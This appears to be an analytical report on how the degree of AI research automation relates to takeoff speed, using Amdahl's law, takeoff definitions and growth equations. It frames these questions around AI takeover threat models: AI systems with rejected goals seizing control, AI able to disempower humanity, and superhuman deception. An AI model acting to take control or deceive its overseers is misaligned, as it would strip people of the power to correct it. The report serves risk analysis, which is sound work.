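# When the automation of AI research and the speed of AI takeoff come apart

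## Why research automation and takeoff speed are usually linked

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals humans would reject make the most consequential decisions about the future. Writers on AI risk have imagined several ways this could happen. In some scenarios, a single system becomes far more capable than any human and seizes control while the world still looks much as it does today. In others, many systems spread gradually through companies, police forces and governments, and people lose their influence with no particular day on which the change becomes final.

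Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how fast capabilities grow in calendar time during that period. A slow takeoff might last decades and a fast one months or less, though people disagree about which capabilities and milestones to count. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, traces the connection between takeoff and takeover back to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

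Speed matters to these writers mainly because it determines how long people have to notice a problem and fix it. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a primer for general readers, describes a slow takeoff in which some humans stay smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches average human intelligence. People could use those years to work alongside the machines, test and retest their programming, and build institutions. With only one year, they could do little of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises a similar concern on a smaller scale in its *Technical primer* (2026): capabilities could improve faster than people can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards.

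The time pressure is worse in some fields than in others. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at the speed of the AI systems. A slow takeoff gives people more chances to change course, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because they may not take those chances and the gradual scenarios also end with humans out of power.

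### What goes into a new model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts, step by step, until the model does well on its training material. A laboratory can make a better model by putting more resources into that procedure or by finding a better procedure. Both approaches draw on researchers, data and computing power ("compute"), and the laboratory uses compute for three separate jobs.

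Researchers come up with ideas and test them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two kinds of staff who do this work, though their roles overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure it doesn't crash, look for bugs and build the datasets and simulated environments in which models train.

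A laboratory then has to test the idea, and the computing power it uses for such tests is called experimental compute. Typically a team trains one small model with the proposed change and another without it, compares them, and judges whether the gain will carry over to a model many times larger. That judgement can be wrong, and checking it at a larger scale takes more compute.

Training compute is the compute used to train the final model. At the leading companies, a single training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Good research reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves it, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. These gains need no new chips, so a laboratory can use them almost at once, whereas factories usually take years to supply better hardware.

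Data is what the model learns from. For a long time the data was text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer, models now also learn from their own attempts, keeping the ones that worked.

Finally, running a finished model takes computing power. This used to matter mostly for serving customers. Once AI systems do research, compute also determines the size of a laboratory's research workforce, because the laboratory can run as many copies of a capable model as it has compute for. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies currently employ.

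Automation increases one input, research labour, by a huge factor. It also helps with data. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built alone. But automation does not directly supply more chips, and a chip running an AI researcher can't be used at the same time to test that researcher's ideas. How much automation speeds up progress therefore depends on how much a shortage of researchers was slowing it.

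To support a large effect, Chan and colleagues argue that if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That seems right, but it doesn't show that adding researchers would speed up progress by as much, because other inputs may run short. A restaurant that loses nine of its ten cooks will serve far fewer meals, but hiring ninety more won't increase its output tenfold if it doesn't have enough stoves.

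### Good's argument

The expectation that automated research will be fast research is much older than the present companies. Its classic statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was mostly concerned with how a brain-like machine might represent meaning, but a single paragraph of the paper became famous. Its argument runs like this:

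1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Therefore, once such a machine exists, there will be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence will fall far behind.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, fills in the step from 3 to 4. Suppose humans design the first ultraintelligent machine. It is better at design than they are, so it can design a machine better than any that humans could make, including itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

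Good thought it more likely than not that all this would begin before 2000. He was already worried about takeover, and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out that condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

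What Good's paragraph does not contain is any premise about time. Premises 1 and 2 concern what a machine is able to design, and a machine that needed ten years to produce each successor would satisfy both of them. Humans would still end up far behind, but over a century or so, and nobody would call that an explosion. To get a fast takeoff out of the argument one has to add something like this:

*Unstated premise: when machines take over the work of design, improvements arrive faster than they did when humans did it, and keep doing so.*

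Chalmers notes that his own version of the final step shows that superintelligence will follow, but not that it will follow "soon after". The timing needs a further premise, for which he suggests that the new machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. He cautiously stipulates that "soon" means "within decades" and thinks "within years" would also be reasonable, but his argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

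The premise could fail even if machines do all the designing. Chalmers says the argument's most crucial assumption is a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Even over endless generations, these gains compound to only about 21% above the starting point, so progress nearly stops although research is fully automated.

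A different argument, which Chalmers calls the "speed explosion", is directly about time. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky stated it briefly in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, as the designers experience time. Once the designers are computer programs, each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so if we ignore physical limits, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years.

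Takeoff is explosive in this argument only because the generation time shrinks, which is the time an AI system takes to produce an improved successor that can itself do research. If every generation also includes a fixed wait for a training run that faster thinking cannot shorten, the generation times no longer add up to a finite total. Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent, since intelligence could increase without the cycle getting faster, and the cycle could get faster without any gain in intelligence beyond speed.

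Later writers have tried to make the missing premise a quantitative question. Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as one about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement a system gets from applying its improved abilities to more design work. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. They use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They improve on Good, who wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, by treating it as a possibility to investigate, since diminishing returns, scarce compute or other factors could weaken the loop.

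### Four pairings

Good's argument also doesn't show that speed requires automation. If his unstated premise holds, it shows only that automation leads to speed. He assumes humans build the first ultraintelligent machine, and he doesn't say whether they get there by small steps or a sudden leap. The degree of research automation (how much of the work of AI research and development is done by AI systems without a human) and takeoff speed are therefore separate variables, which can combine in four ways.

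| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **High automation** | AI systems do most of the research, and each improvement helps bring the next one sooner. | AI systems do most of the research, but something they cannot quickly increase, such as experimental compute, holds progress back. |
| **Low automation** | Humans do most of the research and then find a new method, or gain access to much more compute, that raises capabilities suddenly. | Humans do most of the research, and capabilities grow gradually. |

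Most scenarios of AI takeover assume either high automation of AI research with fast takeoff or low automation with slow takeoff. The rest of this report covers high automation with slow takeoff and low automation with fast takeoff.

Specialists take both possibilities seriously. Toner and colleagues found participants in their July 2025 workshop talking past one another because they pictured automation differently. In the report's "explosion" picture, AI does a growing share of the research, and the boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. In "fizzle", the automated share also grows, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early. In the "expanding pie", humans repeatedly discover that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research may then move very rapidly with people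 still at the centre of it. AI does a good deal of the work in this third picture, so it is not quite a case of low automation, but progress can be fast without human researchers disappearing.

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. This would be expected in both the "explosion" and "fizzle" scenarios, so by itself it is weak evidence for either. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), similarly finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated research, but much less understanding of how far that will accelerate capabilities.

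Automation and speed matter for takeover in different ways. Toner and colleagues name two ways that automating AI research could raise the risks: people may lose the ability to understand and control the research, and they may have less time to respond to what it produces. The workshop report adds that both dangers grow with the degree of automation. For the loss of understanding, this is plausible at any speed, because a laboratory whose AI systems do nearly all the work may lose track of how its models came about even if each new one takes years. But automation reduces the time to respond only if it makes progress faster, which is the premise Good left out. People could also lose that time without automation if human researchers discovered something powerful enough.

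## How automation and takeoff speed are measured

Deciding which of the four combinations describes a laboratory requires measuring how much of the research its AI systems do and how fast capabilities grow. Neither has an agreed unit. The same laboratory can look almost fully automated by one measure and barely automated by another, and some definitions of takeoff speed count only the time after AI has become able to do part of the research.

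### Counting the work that AI does

Code is the easiest thing to count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for the share of new code at Google that AI generates. But lines of code measure the output of only one part of research, and AI can add to that output without taking over any of the work people used to do. If a team that writes 100 lines a day gets an AI system that writes another 900, mostly small tools and tests that nobody would have bothered with before, AI writes 90% of the code even though the people still do as much work as they did.

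A broader measure is the share of research tasks that AI performs. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published such a measure in September 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model graded the answers on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale starts at AL0, where AI has no part in the work, and rises through assistance, collaboration and AI leadership. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise, and at AL5 it works with no human involvement.

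The result depends heavily on how much AI involvement counts as automation. In August 2026, Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, led about 26% of it, and did none of it fully autonomously. If automation means that AI does the work instead of a human, 26% is the closest figure, although people still supervise that work. A company's own model may also give biased estimates of how much the company's model contributes.

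A project is a longer unit of work than a task and includes picking a question, running the experiments and reporting an answer. AI can do most tasks and still lead few projects, because a person has to step in if there is even one step it can't do. If a project has ten steps and AI has a 90% chance of handling each one, independently of the others, it completes the whole project unaided only about 35% of the time. A reader of KSL's headline *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* could easily mistake the figure for a quarter of all projects.

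At the far end of the scale, humans do none of the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the name ASARA for AI that can fully automate AI research. They define it concretely as AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. A company that replaced each researcher with one AI system working at human speed would also have no human researchers, but it would have no more research labour than before.

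Outsiders rarely see records of individual tasks, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest tracking how a company's researchers spend their hours, how many researchers it has, how it divides its compute, and what percentage of its research budget pays for compute. Most of these measures can change for reasons other than automation. A falling headcount might suggest automation, but staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025 even as the AI tools improved, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A bigger share of spending on compute may mean that AI is doing the researchers' work, or only that the company bought more chips for experiments.

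The figures can also seem larger than they are. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Researchers' hours are the most useful of these measures, because any estimate of the time AI saves has to start from how people spent their time before using it.

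### Automatability and research speed-up

All of these measures concern work that AI actually does, whereas automatability is about what it could do. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. They point out that people might keep their jobs even then, because of regulation or because companies are slow to change. A laboratory in a hurry might also automate work that isn't yet automatable, by giving AI tasks that people would do better.

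Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, provide evidence of how automatable AI research is. Most of them test software engineering, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that real research has vaguer goals, lasts longer and requires more coordination. A rising score may show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it still is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

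That effect is the research speed-up, the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress compared with the same laboratory without it. Nobody can observe this comparison directly, so estimates rely on surveys, controlled experiments and models, and many of them measure something narrower. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. One of its forecasters put this at about 2 in 2026.

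Doubling the speed of coding doesn't double the speed of a laboratory's research. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company adds to its products, but the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering explains how both statements can be true. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying point in 1967 about machines with many processors, which speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and make a share *p* of that time go *s* times faster. The accelerated part now lasts *p*/*s*, the rest still lasts 1 − *p*, and so

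speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even if the accelerated part becomes instant, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

*p* is a share of the original working time, so the share of code or tasks that AI handles can be misleading. If coding took up a third of researchers' time and AI now does 90% of the coding, *p* is 0.9 × ⅓, or 0.3. Even if AI did its share of the coding instantly, research would be at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. If AI instead does 90% of all the work, the limit is 1/0.1, or 10. In either case, someone at the laboratory might say that AI does 90% of "the work".

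| Share of working time automated | AI works twice as fast | AI works ten times as fast | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

The limit rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Automating the first half of the work can at most double the pace, while going from 98% to 99% raises the limit from 50 to 100 times the original pace. A laboratory's automated share could therefore climb for years with modest effects, and the last few per cent might then raise the pace more than everything before them. Such large gains are possible only if the AI is much faster than people. If it works only twice as fast, automating 99% of the work doesn't quite double the pace.

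METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, derives the same limit differently in its forecasting note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In its model, people stop doing automated tasks and divide their time among the rest, so once AI has automated half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The note estimates that between 25% and 50% of tasks were automated in January 2026, giving a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times, and describes its inputs as "educated guesses". The model assumes that people are just as useful on their new tasks, which seems generous, since a good programmer may be poor at choosing experiments.

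These speed-ups apply only to labour. In METR's model, research output also depends on compute, and grows with labour raised to a power of at most 0.35. With compute fixed, ten times the labour yields at most about 2.2 times the output, so a laboratory that had automated 90% of its research tasks could be progressing only about twice as fast as it would without AI.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but laboratories can change the list. If writing code takes almost no effort, a team might run ten rough experiments instead of having its best researcher spend a week choosing one. METR excludes this kind of substitution to keep its forecast conservative. AI can also create new work for people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that researchers may shift towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly. If AI instantly does 90% of the work, but checking it takes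 people 20% as long as the whole job used to take, the speed-up is about 3.3 times instead of 10.

People have debated this point in connection with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The blog post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questioned the scenario on the basis of that law. In the discussion that followed, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* suggested reading each of the scenario's milestones as a statement about the AI's weakest relevant skill. On that reading, a "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat people at every research task, including the one that would otherwise limit overall progress. A follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, acknowledged that the original post had misunderstood that milestone but still found the very high speed-ups hard to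 accept.

On this reading, no human tasks remain, so human slowness no longer limits the pace. But this also makes the milestone harder to reach, and a laboratory might spend a long time at 95% or 99% automation. After full automation, something else will limit the pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which that limit is compute.

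### Measures of takeoff speed

People who argue about "slow" and "fast" takeoff often mean different things by those words. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* responds to this problem by cataloguing the definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the calendar time from when a system is roughly at human level to when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He calls a takeoff slow if that takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. The researcher Tobias Baumann objects that there may be no moment at which AI reaches "human level", because it may pass people in one field long before another. He would rather measure how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of the world's economic activity.

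A capability index can measure speed without such milestones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. In 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current level at 161 and the rate of growth at 15 points a year, so a rise to 30 points a year would count as a doubling of speed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. But these differences don't measure how much more a company, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, could accomplish with the newer model.

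Another approach is to look for sudden jumps above the trend. The researcher Katja Grace measures a jump by how many years of past progress it equals. If an index had been rising by 15 points a year, an overnight gain of 45 points would be a three-year jump. Jumps are different from fast progress, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Capabilities could go from human level to far beyond it within a year without a jump, or they could jump once and then return to growing at the old rate.

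Economic growth is the easiest to measure. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had. But the economy may be a poor guide to what AI can do. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, considered measuring how long growth takes to go from 5% to 30% a year, and noted that AI capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks kept the economic effect small or delayed. This is a serious drawback for anyone worried about AI takeover, since a system inside a laboratory might be dangerous before it had earned any money.

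### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson instead measures takeoff by the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. In his terms, AI can readily perform a task once it is capable enough, but can readily automate it only if there is also enough compute to run copies in place of all the people who do it.

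He admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might bring AI to 5%, and by 50% it might have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy if organisations used it wherever that was profitable. He thinks that AI at 100% could very probably disempower humanity permanently if it tried.

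Davidson's measure of takeoff time can be applied even if nobody uses the AI, as his simplest calculation shows. He guesses that getting from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Human investment alone would raise effective compute about tenfold every two years, so takeoff would last about eight years if people only ever used AI for demonstrations.

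Davidson's more detailed simulation, run with his best-guess inputs, gives about 12 years from human investment alone and about 5 with AI automation. Varying the inputs to reflect his uncertainty lowers the median to about 3. The drop from 12 to 5 is the best indication of what automation contributes, because the first figure in his summary's list of 8, 5 and 3 years comes from a cruder calculation. That drop includes the effects of automating hardware research and the wider economy as well as AI research.

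Automation is therefore a cause of speed in his model, and he can still measure a takeoff if he leaves automation out. But he also reports a version that counts only tasks in software and hardware research. Its median is 4.3 years, against 2.9 for tasks in the whole economy, because AI may be able to do 20% of research tasks well before it can do 20% of all tasks, so the measurement starts earlier. The research-only version measures how quickly AI research becomes automatable, so a forecaster who used it to test whether automation goes together with speed would partly be comparing automation with itself.

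### Milestones that begin with automated coding

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) connects takeoff to research automation much more closely. It uses these milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI that can do all of an AI project's coding and replace its entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** an AI that can fully automate AI research and make all human researchers obsolete.
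- **Superintelligent AI Researcher:** an AI that is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** an AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

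In 2026 the AI Futures Project described the Automated Coder differently, as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This describes the company's preference, so an AI could qualify while the company still employs engineers who do useful work.

The group's takeoff forecasts run from the Automated Coder to one of the last two milestones. The economist Li Gan uses a similar starting point in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a takeoff that lasts 1.5 years at full speed. Its capability index is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

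A framework built on these milestones leaves little room for a fast takeoff with low automation. Suppose human researchers, with little help from AI, find a method that within a year takes AI from well below human programmers to well above top experts in every field. Most of the rise happens before the Automated Coder arrives and measurement begins. The measured takeoff might last a few weeks, or no time at all if one new model passes both milestones at once. If the rise continues for another six months after the Automated Coder arrives, coding can be automated throughout the measured takeoff. Automation can then stay low only if the laboratory chooses not to use the system for coding or if most of its research lies outside coding.

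Some of the AI Futures Project's simulations go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades even though AI does all the research, and it resumes only with more compute.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A Superintelligent AI Researcher is extremely good at AI research, while an artificial superintelligence is extremely good at nearly all kinds of work. To connect the two, the AI Futures Project has to translate ability at AI research into general ability, and it calls its translation very rough. Cunningham and colleagues show why these two abilities might not rise together.

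They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which affect economic output. Better algorithms raise narrow capabilities, which help to produce still better algorithms. This loop doesn't depend on broad capabilities, though they may also benefit from better algorithms. AI research could therefore keep accelerating, under a condition given in the next section, while broad capabilities grew at an ordinary rate.

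Elasticity here means the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If algorithmic efficiency grows by 10%, then 20%, then 40% in successive years, but this elasticity falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, broad capabilities grow by about 8% every year even though the research is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could happen if scaling up present methods is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of data holds it back in other practical fields.

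Even the narrow acceleration might be short. Training a model involves many processes, and AI will probably be better at improving some of them than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where total compute is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the compute, eliminating all of that one's compute use would only double overall efficiency. This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of working time. Some processes also have a maximum efficiency, and one that already runs at 50% of its maximum can improve only by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call the result in such cases a "growth spurt", which looks like the start of an explosion until the easy gains run out.

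Broad capabilities could also accelerate without AI doing any research. More useful AI brings in more money, which pays for more training compute, which makes the AI more useful. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a larger version of their model. The loop doesn't involve better algorithms, and it would probably be slower than one that does, because companies have to build data centres and buy chips.

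Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that dividing capabilities cleanly into narrow and broad is a strong simplification. Narrow gains would probably extend to other work where a computer can check the answer, including much of mathematics and programming. They could also suddenly lead to broad gains, for instance if a system built to do well on research benchmarks discovered how to learn from very few examples while in use. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

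Current measures of takeoff speed may all miss the capabilities that matter most for takeover. Davidson notes that his framework can't predict when AI will be superhuman at persuasion or deception. If an AI system keeps finding cheaper ways to train models but gets no better at persuading people, running organisations or acquiring resources, a measure of training efficiency would show a fast takeoff, while a measure of those other capabilities would show none.

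### Definitions that let the two vary independently

For automation and speed to vary independently, speed should be measured without reference to AI research, and automation without reference to progress. Some proposed measures of automation do refer to progress. For example, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend tracking the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which they list both as a direct measure of AI progress and as a possible sign of automation. It is a good measure of progress, but a method that cut the compute by nine tenths would change the metric by the same amount whether human researchers or AI found it.

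| Measure of takeoff speed | Can it be fast when AI does little of the research? | Can it be slow when AI does most of the research? |
|---|---|---|
| Years from human level to far beyond it | Yes | Yes |
| Growth rate on an index of broad capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Size of a jump above trend | Yes | Yes, but a smooth fast takeoff also scores low |
| Growth of the world economy | Yes | Yes, but it may lag far behind capabilities |
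| Years from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Years from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | Only if laboratories leave capable AI largely unused | Yes |
| Years from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Only in special cases | Yes |

Calendar time between two broad milestones is the best of these measures for studying takeover, because it directly shows how long people have to respond. An index of broad capabilities can track progress between the milestones.

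Automation and takeoff speed can't be made fully independent by any choice of milestones, because an AI that surpasses people at virtually everything also surpasses them at AI research, so that research is automatable by the time such an AI exists. But the research that led to it could have been done by people, AI systems or both. Automation is therefore measured as the share of that research that AI systems actually did, counted in the working time it would have taken people without AI. By these measures, a laboratory where AI did 95% of the research can take twenty years to get from one milestone to the other, while a laboratory where AI did 10% can take six months.

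## When automated research makes progress accelerate

Replacing human researchers with AI systems can give a laboratory a one-time speedup by greatly increasing its research labour. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies this test to a laboratory that has automated all its research and gets no new hardware. Its progress can come only from software, meaning everything except the chips, including training methods, data and code. If progress still accelerates, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

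The report illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory whose computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers, which together write two papers a month. Whether progress accelerates from there depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

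| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months | Papers needed, if the number rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. If the number doubles, every doubling takes two months. If it rises by half, each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and all the doublings together take eight months, after which efficiency would be infinite. The laboratory has no human workers in any of these cases, so the degree of automation is the same.

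### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- *A* is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- *E* is effective research labour, which counts the work of AI systems in equivalent researchers.
- *λ* (lambda) is the effect of adding labour. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
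- *β* (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, which is E^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive *β*, growth slows as *A* rises. To keep the same growth rate after *A* doubles, a laboratory needs 2^(β/λ) times as much research labour.

Under full automation, better software by itself supplies extra labour. Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion, so that E = kA for some constant *k*. This is easy to justify if better software lets AI systems run on less compute, since a laboratory that needs half the compute for each AI researcher can run twice as many. It is harder to justify if better software makes training more efficient, because the laboratory then gets better AI researchers rather than a larger number of them. Chan and colleagues call the assumption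 "potentially questionable" in that case.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example of how a model can go wrong by treating quality and quantity as interchangeable. Such a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

If E = kA does hold, the growth rate becomes k^λ · A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words if

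r = λ/β > 1

This ratio, *r*, is called the returns to research effort. When *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. When it is 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and when it is below 1, growth fades even though AI does all the research. In the imaginary laboratory, *r* is about 0.63 if the number of papers triples and 1.7 if the number rises by half.

### From 4.5 months to a tenfold pace

To see how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues use values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill's 2025 analysis of three fields of AI research. Averaging across the fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality requires about 1.65 times as much labour as the last, but it also doubles the labour available.

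The rest of the calculation goes like this:

1. The growth rate is proportional to A^(1.40−1.01), or A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, *A* has to double about 8.5 times.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.
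5. Nine doublings, each 76% as long as the one before, take about 17 months in total.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Software quality would have risen several hundredfold, which is probably well within physical limits. Davidson and Houlden assume in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after full automation before reaching those limits.

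The 17-month figure depends on *λ* as well as *r*. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is strange to expect of people or AI systems working in parallel. Tadepalli uses the same equation but does not let *λ* exceed 1. If *r* stays at 1.39, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months when *λ* is 1 and about 44 months when *λ* is 0.5. Acceleration can be even slower when *r* is barely above 1. With *λ* at 1.10 and *β* still at 1.01, reaching a tenfold pace would take more than five years and require about a hundred-billion-fold increase in software quality, and progress might reach physical limits before then.

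But the calculation leaves out the jump in speed when a laboratory first gains a huge automated workforce. Forethought roughly estimates that this jump could shorten the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the same equation would give a tenfold pace in under four months.

Taken literally, the equation also produces infinite progress after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Economists have tested such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, so even the earlier part of the curve extrapolates far beyond the data.

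### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* from human researchers' past progress, before anyone automates AI research. If software quality has grown at a steady rate, *r* is that rate divided by the growth rate of research labour. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to tell whether the loop would explode, by checking whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown.

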